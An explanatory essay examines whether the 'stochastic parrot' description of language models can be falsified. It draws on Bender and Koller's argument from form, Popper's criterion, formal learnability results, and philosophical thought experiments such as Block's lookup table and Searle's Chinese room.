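# Is the "stochastic parrot" claim about language models unfalsifiable?

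## What the phrase claims and what makes a claim falsifiable

"Stochastic parrot" is a name for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats speech without knowing what the words mean. The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the phrase in 2021 for systems that, in their view, string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Critics object that no achievement by a model could count against this claim, which would make it unfalsifiable. Defenders reply that the phrase is about how the text is produced and whether anyone means it, so achievements are the wrong thing to look at. The two sides disagree partly because the phrase combines several claims, and evidence bears on them very differently.

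### The 2021 passage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. The definition covers both the word-counting programs of earlier decades, which guessed each word from the handful before it, and the neural networks that came after. The paper stresses their difference in size. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion and learned from 570 gigabytes. Models on that scale could summarize a text or answer questions about it with very little extra training, and sometimes none.

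Most of the paper is about the risks and costs of this growth. Training uses energy and costs money, and the people harmed by the environmental damage are rarely the ones who benefit. Text from the web over-represents some groups and reflects their prejudices, and the collections of text had become too big for anyone to document. Bender told UW News, her university's news service, that the paper was the first exhaustive review of the literature on such risks. The paper became famous before it was published. According to the slides of a 2024 talk by Bender, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Google asked Gebru, then its employee, to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors, and the dispute that ended her job there drew intense press interest.

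The parrot comparison appears late in the paper by Bender and colleagues, in a section on why people find meaning in machine-generated text. They reproduce a fluent series of questions and answers about the Russian mercenary company Wagner, most of it written by GPT-3, and call it only "seemingly" coherent. They argue that people understand one another by working out what the other person believes, intends and takes for granted. Readers do this automatically, even with a stranger's text, so they also do it with text from a machine.

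"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a language model's text expresses a communicative intent, and also that the text draws on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Somebody who writes "the bridge is closed" usually wants somebody else to know that it is, and that is their communicative intent. In this example, a model of the world would be some internal stand-in for the bridge, the road and the river. A model of the reader's state of mind would be something such as a guess that the reader was about to drive that way.

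"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" justifies these denials by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine cannot share them. This reason supports some of the denials better than others. An intent to communicate and a model of the reader are for sharing thoughts, so the absence of sharing from training is relevant to both. It is much less clear why that absence should rule out a model of the world. A system that predicts the next move in written records of chess games might do better with some internal representation of the board, whether or not its training included sharing thoughts. The passage contains no separate argument on this point.

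The sentence containing the parrot phrase also makes two kinds of claim. The first describes a process: a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine". (That guidance fits a little oddly with "haphazardly".) The second is that the model does this "without any reference to meaning", and whether that is true depends on what meaning is. Bender's shortened version of the sentence in her 2024 slides drops the words about probability but keeps the denial of meaning, which suggests that she considers the denial more important.

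### Bender and Koller's argument from form

Bender and colleagues offer experimental and theoretical support for the view that language models do not understand. The experimental support comes from researchers who removed accidental cues from test questions and so showed that models had been relying on those cues. The theoretical support comes from "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller.

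Bender and Koller start from definitions. Form is the observable side of language: marks on a page, bytes, movements of the mouth and tongue. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, and they write it as

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I contains every pairing of the two. M is the set of pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use e to convey i. One expression can belong to many pairs. A speaker can say "It's cold in here" to report the temperature or to get somebody to shut the window. On this account, understanding means recovering i from e in a given context. Bender and Koller distinguish this intent from an expression's standing meaning, the conventional content that "It's cold in here" has in both uses.

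A system trained on text alone receives members of E but none of I. Because it never receives a complete pair, Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot, even in principle, learn the relation between E and I.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

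With small talk this goes well. A remark about a pretty sunset has a familiar sort of reply. Next A describes a coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, and O sends back "Cool idea! Great job!", as B has often done on hearing news. A is content, though O has no idea what a coconut is, because A supplies the meaning that the reply seems to have. Then a bear attacks. A has only a stick and asks what to do. Nothing in the old messages fits, O cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with any object, and no useful advice arrives. If A survives, A will know that something is wrong with B. (Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got nonsense.)

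In the catapult episode, O performs well but still does not understand, so good performance does not prove understanding. In the bear episode, O's lack of understanding leads to a failure that A can observe. The definitions alone support only the conclusion from the catapult episode. Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that the proof is convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning", though not all, and that on its own it does not predict how a model will behave on text-only tasks. Giving advice about a bear by telegraph is such a task. Predicting that O will fail at it requires the further premise that nobody can give good advice in a new situation without the link between words and things. That premise could turn out to be false even if the definitions are correct.

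### Four readings

People who use the phrase draw on different parts of these two papers. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* that the phrase is now widely used, in varying senses, for models very unlike those of 2021. It helps to distinguish four claims.

The mechanism reading treats "stitching together" as literal, meaning that models recombine text by surface statistics and have no world model. A world model, here, is an internal representation whose structure matches the things a text is about and which the system uses to produce its output. Zimmerman and colleagues formulate a strict version, the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that one can explain everything a model does by which symbols tend to occur together, plus surface syntax and similar patterns. A parrot in this sense can recombine memorized sentences as well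 as repeat them. They warn that if patterns of any degree of abstraction count, then nearly all learning is pattern matching and the hypothesis excludes nothing, so it must be limited to surface patterns to be testable.

The grounding reading is Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. The 2021 paper says that the training data "is only form". Grounding is a connection between words and something outside language, such as images, actions or the results of running code, and Bender and Koller allowed that training with such connections might change their conclusion. Bowman notes that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that also train on images or on labels supplied by people. Today's chatbots are even further from the 2021 definition. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes how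 developers tune them against a "reward model" of what human raters prefer, and then add retrieved documents and intermediate reasoning steps. None of this refutes the grounding reading, but it does raise the question of how many current systems the reading still covers.

According to the intent reading, a model's text expresses no communicative intent. This reading draws on a philosophical tradition that Stone and Stojnić trace to Paul Grice, who in 1957 explained meaning something as intending to affect an audience partly through the audience's recognition of that intention. Stone and Stojnić find it hard to fit chatbots into this account, because a reward model scores pieces of text, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey one proposition than to texts that convey another.

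They nevertheless think the chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse carries out a test at four. The doctor didn't intend to instruct the nurse, but it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning. What a sentence means can differ from what a speaker means by it. Bender and colleagues do not clearly separate the two when they describe the reader's comprehension of implicit meaning as an illusion. So one can accept that a chatbot intends nothing and still hold that its sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true.

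On the final reading, the accountability reading, nobody answers for the text a model produces. Bender and colleagues warn that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". In a footnote they consider models that a larger system steers towards a chosen style or topic, and they deny that such steering amounts to communicative intent. One test they suggest for telling the two apart is whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. They also recall a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" and readers assumed the words were his. Because this reading is about people and institutions, looking inside the model would not settle it.

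Some of the four claims could be true while others are false. For example, a company could accept or refuse responsibility for a program's output whether the program has an excellent world model or only counts words.

### Falsifiability and how claims escape it

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the line between scientific statements and all others. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) wrote that a scientific statement must be capable of conflicting with some conceivable observation. His model case is Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implies that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly out of place. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse and compare the picture with one taken at night. The theory would have failed if the comparison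 had shown no shift, but Arthur Eddington's expedition found one in 1919.

Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. On this theory, a man who drowns a child needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies rescuing a child needs to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Because the theory explains both acts equally well, neither could count as evidence against it.

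In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper defines the idea more exactly. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible statement of particular fact, and he calls the statements it rules out its potential falsifiers. A falsifiable theory need not be false; Einstein's was falsifiable and passed its test. The definition also means that a critic who believes recent models have refuted the parrot claim cannot consistently call the same reading of it unfalsifiable. To count a theory as refuted, Popper wanted an effect that others can reproduce, not a single stray result, and he wanted the parties to agree beforehand on which observations would count.

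A claim can avoid refutation by being true by definition, like the claim that all bachelors are unmarried. Popper saw that scientific laws can become true by definition without any change in wording. If physicists call a clock accurate only when it agrees with the laws of mechanics, no accurate clock can ever contradict those laws. He conceded that nobody can detect this from the sentences alone, and that one has to watch what people do when a result threatens the theory. The grounding reading is the most vulnerable to this problem. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) presents Bender and Koller as holding that form-only systems fail to understand "by definition", which could easily be criticized as circular.

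Other claims are about the world, but no observation could refute them. Popper's example is "Every occurrence has a cause". If investigators find no cause for a catastrophe, the statement is not refuted, since they may have missed the cause. The intent reading would be unfalsifiable in the same way if "intent" meant a private state that leaves no trace in a system's behaviour, training or internal workings, but not if there were some agreed outward or inward sign of intent.

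A claim can also start out testable and stop being so because its supporters revise it after each failure. Popper thought this had happened to the Marxist theory of history. Its early predictions were false, and its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence, so the fault lay in how they treated the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* contrasts this case with psychoanalysis, which he thought had been compatible with all possible behaviour from the start. Popper accepted a revision if the theory then forbade more than it had before, but he ruled out quiet changes in how a word is used. The second rule is harder to follow than the first when a claim depends on terms as vague as "meaning" and "understanding".

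Popper said that an unfalsifiable theory is not for that reason unimportant or "meaningless", and he expected that much of what Freud and Adler had seen might one day become part of a testable psychology. But such a theory cannot claim the support of empirical evidence. A defender may therefore hold the grounding reading as true by definition, provided they do not also cite the models' errors as evidence for it. Defenders of the mechanism reading cannot do the same, because Bender and colleagues supported their denial of understanding with experiments on altered test questions. If a model's failure on such a test counts for the mechanism reading, success on an equally careful test has to count against it.

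## The objection that no result could count against it

Critics who call the stochastic parrot claim unfalsifiable usually argue in three steps:

1. A claim about what language models can do must rule out some performance. If models do not understand text, there should be something they cannot do with it.
2. Models have repeatedly done things that supporters of the claim thought out of reach, and the supporters have not withdrawn it.
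3. Therefore the claim rules out no performance.

Arithmetic illustrates the second step. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) wrote that completing the sentence "Three plus five equals" was beyond the ability of "any pure LM", meaning any system that has only learned to predict text. GPT-3, which was such a system, could do small sums the same year. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, cites the example and adds drily that the goalposts have moved since.

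But the third step does not follow from the second. Suppose somebody says that no chess program will ever beat a grandmaster, and keeps saying it after one has. The speaker is wrong and stubborn, but the claim was falsifiable, because it ruled out something that then happened. To reach the third step, a critic has to show either that supporters never meant the parrot claim to exclude such performances or that they changed what it excludes after models had succeeded.

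### How the objection took shape

The dispute is older than the phrase "stochastic parrot". In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) traces it to a 2018 Twitter discussion, the "Semantics Megathread". He reports that the claim that nobody can learn meaning from form alone had since caused debate and sometimes "outright confusion". Bender and Koller wrote their paper partly to clear up this confusion.

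An early attack on the 2021 paper did not raise this objection. *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (Lissack, 2021) criticized a draft circulating in December 2020 as opinion presented as research. Lissack, one of the paper's harshest opponents, listed twelve presuppositions behind the draft, mostly about fairness, environmental impact and offensive language. But he agreed with the paper about the models, writing that GPT-3's text was not the product of coherent reasoning, "no matter how much it may resemble the same". Taken literally, that is a version of the parrot claim that no output could refute.

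Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in their part of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, came much closer to the objection. They separate the question of what it would mean for a system to understand language from the question of how anyone could find out that it does. People often confuse the two. They describe three families of answers to the first question. Internalists think that understanding means forming the right internal representations in response to language. Referentialists think it means being in a position to know what would make a sentence true. Pragmatists think it requires only a reliable disposition to use language in the right way.

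Performance can settle the question only for pragmatists, and even they must agree on which performances count. Potts and colleagues observe that people tend to stop agreeing on this once a system succeeds. Several programs had passed versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, but few people called them intelligent as a result. When models beat the estimated human score on a language benchmark, researchers generally concluded that "the test was flawed, not that the target was reached". Potts and colleagues described this pattern, which appears in the second step of the objection, before ChatGPT existed.

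Potts and colleagues charitably suggest that people who reject a passed test may have been internalists or referentialists all along. On those views, a crude system might pass because the test has gaps, and a system that does understand might fail because the prompt was badly worded. They propose examining a model's internal representations and altering them experimentally. The first step of the objection is therefore too narrow, since a claim can rule out an internal structure instead of a performance. But a supporter who defends the claim this way has to say which structure would count against it.

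Researchers can also be right that a test was flawed. Bender and Koller cite an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, which had done surprisingly well at a task about the reasoning behind arguments. Some words in the answer options gave the correct answer away. Niven and Kao added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that these words no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. Their criticism of the original test led to a new prediction that could have failed, but a critic who objects to a test after a model passes it, and proposes no better one, makes no such prediction.

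Agüera y Arcas (2022), a vice president at Google Research, responded in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* to people who say that machine learning is "just statistics" by arguing that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". His evidence is a set of conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. When he told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke, LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, it answered that the violin broke. The fragile object comes second in one sentence and first in the other, so word order alone does not give the answer.

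He concedes that a philosopher could still call this mere symbol manipulation. To the extent that this claim is unfalsifiable, he writes, it is hard to argue with, as is the claim that there are philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings that behave exactly like people but have no inner experience. He would retire the idea until somebody can tell "fake understanding" from the real kind.

The conversations are weak evidence. Agüera y Arcas picked them himself, and he warns that LaMDA's replies are sometimes off-target. A system that only counted words might also choose the bottle and the violin, because both probably appear near "broke" more often than bowling balls do. His proposal about fake understanding depends on his view that we can learn about another being's interior only by interacting with it. That may be roughly true of people, but researchers can read and change every number inside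 a language model. They could therefore define "fake understanding" in a testable way, for example as reaching a correct answer without representing the objects involved.

The demand for falsifiability applies to enthusiasts too. Mossel (2026) argues that reports of language models deriving new science or showing human-level general intelligence fail Popper's test, partly because nobody can search the training data to check whether a finding is new. This worry is reasonable when somebody might have published the result somewhere obscure. It is much weaker when a model proves something that specialists had long tried and failed to prove, as models have since done.

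### Is the argument from form circular?

Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, objects instead that Bender and Koller's argument is circular. If meaning is by definition the relation M, which links expressions to intents about something outside language, then a system trained only on expressions cannot learn it. Gyges calls this "deductively valid and trivially true", and adds that no observation could falsify it because it follows from the definitions. Other definitions would give other results. Distributional accounts, for example, treat a word's pattern of use as at least part of its meaning, and text is full of such patterns. Stephen Downes, reacting to a press profile of Bender, similarly wrote that arguments like these "beg the very question they purport to prove".

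But the argument as Gyges states it is not valid. Its premises define M and describe what the system receives in training, and neither rules out working out the relation from one side of it. A codebreaker who has only an enciphered message may work out which symbol stands for which letter without ever seeing a matching pair. This example is not a refutation, because the codebreaker already knows English and the octopus in Bender and Koller's story doesn't. But it does show that the step from "never receives M" to "cannot learn M" needs a reason.

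Bender and Koller supply that further premise themselves. They write that if the training data is only form, "there is not sufficient signal" to learn M. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reconstructs the argument the same way, with "meaning cannot be learned from linguistic form alone" as a separate step. Bender and Koller also grant that whatever the octopus learns reflects the two speakers' intents. So text carries some trace of what people mean, and the dispute is about whether that trace is enough to learn M.

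Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) distinguish two claims in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. The first is that if meaning consists in picking out objects in the world, a system with no contact with the world lacks it in a direct sense, which leaves nothing to investigate. Bender and Koller go further and claim that such a system cannot even emulate understanding. This second claim can be studied mathematically.

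Merrill and colleagues took their cue from computer code. Programmers write checks such as "assert x == 3", which halt a program unless x equals 3. Because programmers expect their checks to pass, a system that reads many of them receives clues about which expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner with unlimited access to such clues. It can name any two expressions, e and e′, and any surrounding text κ, and an oracle answers

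1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise,

where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in the context κ. The learner never sees the values themselves. After finitely many questions it must turn each expression into a representation of its own. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can always tell from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a given context.

The learner succeeds with simple arithmetic. It represents "2+2" by going through possible strings in a fixed order, querying whether each one equals "2+2", and using the first match, say "4". The first match for "1+3" is also "4", so the two expressions get the same representation, while "2+3" gets a different one. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid.

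The learner can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose each program in a set checks whether some number n is less than a hidden number m, which may be infinite. The learner must determine when "n < m" has the same value as "True". It queries the oracle for n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1,000, and the oracle returns 1 each time. If m is infinite, the two expressions are always equal. If m is 1,001, they stop being equal at n = 1,001. The learner receives the same answers in both cases, so it builds the same representations, which are wrong in one of them. Querying larger numbers doesn't help, because any finite list of queries has a largest n, and m could be one more than that.

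This proof's setting is very different from the octopus thought experiment. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder to learn than code. Their standard of success allows no mistakes in any of infinitely many contexts, and no human speaker meets it. If n has a maximum, the difficulty goes away. For numbers up to 1,000, the learner can find what it needs in about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person with the same answers would be just as stuck as the learner, because the missing information is about m.

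Even so, the two results together count against the charge of circularity. The same sort of clue is enough for one kind of language and not for another, which could not happen if the definitions had settled the matter in advance. (The success is a modest one. A learner that puts "2+2" together with "4" need not have any idea how many four is.)

The argument could still become circular, depending on how "grounding" is defined. As Gyges points out, Bender and Koller accept that tests in a collection of Java code would give a learner partial grounding. Ordinary prose contains similar clues, such as Merrill and colleagues' example "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", from which a reader can learn that two descriptions refer to the same animal. If clues like this count as grounding, no large collection of text is purely form, and the claim applies to no real model. And if a defender waits until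 a text-only model succeeds and then counts whatever helped it as grounding, nothing can refute the claim. The defender can avoid this by deciding beforehand what counts.

### Unfalsifiable and false at once

Gyges also has a section headed "The Argument Is Empirically False". This looks like a contradiction, because evidence cannot refute an unfalsifiable claim.

Most of the contradiction disappears because Gyges applies "false" and "unfalsifiable" to different claims. Gyges calls two claims false: the 2021 description of models as "haphazardly stitching together" text, and Bender and Koller's remark that neural representations are not enough to build a coconut catapult. As evidence against them, Gyges cites research on models' internal representations and GPT-4's answers to practical questions. The essay then sets these empirical criticisms aside and takes up the inference from the definition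 of meaning, which Gyges calls unfalsifiable. Gyges also concludes only that the theory has failed "as far as" it was ever testable science. This amounts to a dilemma for defenders, since either the claim predicts something about models, in which case Gyges thinks the prediction has failed, or it predicts nothing and is only a consequence of a definition.

Bender and Koller's wording helps explain why critics keep calling the claim both unfalsifiable and false. They predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", which commits them only to the existence of such a test. If a model passes a hundred tests, the hundred-and-first might be the sensitive one. The prediction has the same form as Popper's "Every occurrence has a cause". When Bender and Koller name a particular test, such as finishing "Three plus five equals", their prediction is falsifiable,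 and in that case it was wrong. A critic can therefore consistently say that the general prediction is unfalsifiable as it stands and that at least one of the specific predictions is false.

### Seven versions of the claim

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* applies this kind of separation to the whole debate. It lists seven claims that people make with the phrase and gives each a verdict, for the time of the 2021 paper and for now:

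| Version | What it claims about language models | Then | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow statistics about which words come after which | Never alive | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Their apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Wounded | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | They lack the right kind of internal process for reasoning | Alive | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | They cannot really revise their beliefs | Alive | Dead |
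| Teleological | They have no genuine goals | Alive | Ill |
| Social normative | They have no social role and cannot answer for their claims | Alive | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Immortal but incorporeal | Unkillable |

Some of the verdicts are debatable. A Markov chain is a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, so any model that chooses its next word from a limited stretch of earlier text is technically one, if that whole stretch counts as the state. The post rejects the narrower idea that models just store how often words follow one another. The commenter who raised the arithmetic example doubts that Bender and her co-authors meant this, since they describe big steps between the old word-counting programs and modern networks. Calling the frozen version alive in 2021 is also odd, because the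 post itself notes that GPT-3 could already learn from examples in its prompt.

According to the post, only two of the seven versions are unkillable: the spiritual one, which it says serious critics of language models do not hold, and the social normative one, on which reasoning requires being answerable to other people. The post calls the social normative version "caged" because it concerns a system's standing in society and not its abilities. Better engineering could not refute it, but that does not make it unfalsifiable, since societies can change whom or what they hold to account. The post's verdicts on the other five versions assume that evidence counts, though it warns that two of them can turn into the spiritual version. If a defender keeps denying that a model's reasoning or goals are "genuine" without saying what genuine ones would look like, no experiment can count against the claim.

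The commenter thinks the list of seven versions leaves out an important claim, the one about connection to things in the world. This missing claim is the grounding reading, which Gyges calls circular.

The commenter also distinguishes between descriptive and prescriptive versions of a claim. Before large language models, linguists could reasonably hold the descriptive theory that only speakers who share a social context can understand language. The commenter believes that the models have provided evidence against it. In the prescriptive version, language models are by definition incapable of using language, so no ability they show could prove otherwise. Since the same sentence can express either version, a good way to find out which one a speaker means is to ask, before the next model comes out, what it would have to do to change the speaker's mind.

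### Whether defenders changed their ground

The charge that critics shift between versions of the claim is the most serious part of the objection, because shifting could make a set of testable claims untestable. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* borrows Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for people who agree on a phrase while meaning different things by it. In such an alliance, critics who lose the argument over one version "can shift to another without acknowledging the move". The commenter also has the impression that sceptics have increasingly moved to prescriptive versions as models improved.

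Neither of them documents a case in which a named person did this. The post describes what the ambiguity allows and says that the effect need not be intentional. An apparent retreat can also have a more innocent explanation. If one critic says in 2021 that models are brittle and another says in 2026 that models are not accountable, an observer who treats "the parrot people" as one speaker will see a retreat, even though neither critic has changed position.

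Bender has largely kept to her original claim. In September 2023, half a year after the release of GPT-4, she was still using the contrast between form and meaning to explain why language models don't "understand" (Bender, 2023, *ChatGP-why*). This fits the complaint that she did not withdraw the claim, but not the complaint that she replaced it with another.

The closest thing to a shift comes from Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors on the 2021 paper. According to a late addition to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell exempts "AI systems" from the label in a 2026 blog post and defends the phrase for a new reason, as a guard against treating software as human. The exemption narrows the way many people use the phrase, but it is less clearly a retreat from the 2021 paper, which defined a language model as a system trained to predict text and already warned that readers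 find a mind behind fluent writing where there is none.

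## The reply that performance is the wrong test

Defenders of the phrase reply that they were never talking about what models can achieve. They argue that two systems can produce the same text by different means, so good text does not reveal how a system made it. Nor does the quality of a text settle whether it has meaning or whether anyone intends that meaning. They add that nobody takes responsibility for a model's text, however good it is. Each of these points has some merit, but each is a defense of a different claim.

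### What its authors use the phrase for

In 2021 Bender and colleagues were reviewing risks, not testing what models could do. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, Bender describes the parrot as an illustration meant "to make vivid" that language models produce only the form of language. She now prefers the verb "to parrot" to the noun, since real parrots have inner lives. She also responds to the objection that models rarely repeat their training text word for word, saying that "stochastic" already covers this because the output is random but follows the probabilities.

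Bender also recalls that she and her coauthors felt they were on "thin ice". In late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of other programs. A transcription program, for example, would turn a recording into several candidate sentences and use a language model to rank them, so the information still came from the speaker. In the parrot passage, they looked ahead to people using models to write text, and warned that readers would take the result for the words of someone accountable. This forecast about people could have failed. Bender thinks events have gone further than the forecast, since companies now encourage people to use the models as sources of information.

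In the same interview she says that calling a model a stochastic parrot is no insult, because "it's just a description". But descriptions can be false, and some, such as "the bridge is closed", are easy to check. Bender's description has also become broader. She says the phrase means that a model has no inner life, whereas in the 2021 passage it meant that a model lacks communicative intent, a model of the world and a model of the reader. A system could represent a chessboard without having any inner life, and the representation is much easier to test for.

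In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who led a 2023 paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), the Computer History Museum's report of the event, she said that the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody should hide the data that would help to check it. She argued that text that looks like reasoning is really a test of how closely a system models its training data.

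Bubeck also rejected test scores as a measure of understanding. He said that benchmarks show progress, but people can judge understanding only by talking to a system and probing how deep it goes. He called understanding "in the eye of the beholder". By that standard, someone who sees no understanding cannot be wrong, so his position is at least as hard to refute as Bender's.

Bender's complaint about hidden data is different from the view that performance is irrelevant. Gebru makes a similar complaint in Satyanarayana's interview *Timnit Gebru* (2026), where she says that AI researchers neglect basic practices such as testing a system on data it wasn't trained on. A high score means little if the model has already seen the test questions. But this objection assumes that a high score on unseen questions would mean something, so it is a reason to run better tests.

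Both women also put the burden of proof on the other side. In Duran's November 2026 podcast *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that journalists ask her how she knows that "magical machine gods" don't exist, and that she tells them she is the wrong person to ask. That is reasonable for machine gods. But the claim that models do not understand needs its own support, because a burden of proof only justifies saying that nobody has shown that they do. Bender does offer support, mainly the argument from form that she made with Koller. So she treats the phrase as a description that follows from an argument, not as a hypothesis that the next model might refute.

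### Lookup tables and the Chinese room

Philosophers noticed long before language models that the same output can come from very different processes. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The test then goes like this:

1. The judge types a remark, A.
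2. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints the next line, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the line after that.

Block imagines a machine whose every reply is sensible because a sensible person chose it in advance. The machine only matches strings, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

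If Block is right, no transcript can refute the claim that a particular system is a lookup table. An engineer could still refute it by opening the machine and finding no stored conversations. So a claim can be falsifiable even if no behaviour could refute it. To support their objection, the critics would have to show that no observation of any kind could refute the parrot claim, but the defenders' reply implies only that no behaviour could.

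Behaviour is not useless here either. Suppose that a conversation can continue sensibly in just ten ways after each word. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew that nobody could build his machine, and for his purposes it was enough that the machine is possible in principle. But GPT-3 had only about 10¹¹ parameters. If a system of that size copes with a wide range of conversations that nobody prepared it for, it cannot be looking up the answers. Its behaviour and its size together rule out a mechanism that its behaviour alone could not. (It might still be using shallow statistics, which take up far less room than a table.)

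John Searle's Chinese room argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), resembles this one but has a different consequence. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. When people outside pass him questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for matching and copying symbols and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing the man lacks, and that running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

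One well-known response is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics reply that the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the memorized system understands. Another response is to put the computer in a robot with a camera. Searle answers that the camera only supplies more symbols.

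Examining a machine's internals shows whether it is a lookup table, but it doesn't answer Searle's question, because his argument covers every program, even one that simulates each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but he denied that running a program could make them think. His argument would be unaffected if researchers found an accurate world model inside a language model. A defender of the parrot claim who relies on Block therefore has to take evidence from inside models seriously. One who relies on Searle can ignore that evidence, but then can't use the details of how language models work to support the claim, because Searle's conclusion would be the same for any other program.

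### Other theories of meaning

In a WHYY radio interview, *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities of human speech*, Bender says that a language model has no access to communicative intent. She says it has only "a shadow" of the conventional meaning of words, which it gets because words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. This is milder than the 2021 wording, "without any reference to meaning". It implies that a model captures some conventional meaning, and the dispute is about how much.

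Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, prefers a distributional account, on which a description of the contexts where a word appears gives its meaning. In Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), a magazine profile of Bender, he criticizes the view that words get their meaning only by referring to things, calling it a narrow, twentieth-century position. On the distributional account, a system trained on text does learn meaning, more or less by definition. Bender and Koller's definition supports their own conclusion in the same way. Manning also told Weil that he finds meaning difficult to define.

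Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, offer a theory that leaves more of the question open to evidence. They argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role, meaning its relations to other concepts. People can know what "unicorn" means, though unicorns don't exist, because they know how unicorns relate to horses, horns and legends. If meaning is conceptual role, a model has it to the extent that its internal states are related to one another in the right ways. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers have to examine those relations, because a model's architecture, training data and training objective can't settle the matter. This contradicts Bender and Koller, who reason from the training data. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, a model's test performance wouldn't settle the matter either.

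Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend another view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They accept that the connection between words and things matters, but argue that a speaker can inherit it from other people. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could. Similarly, a model learns from text written by people who used the words to talk about things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

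The proposal's weak point is what it takes to belong to the community. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea for names, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If a model has no intentions, it cannot meet that condition. A defender of the phrase could therefore use the intent reading to protect the grounding reading, but then either both readings hold or both fail.

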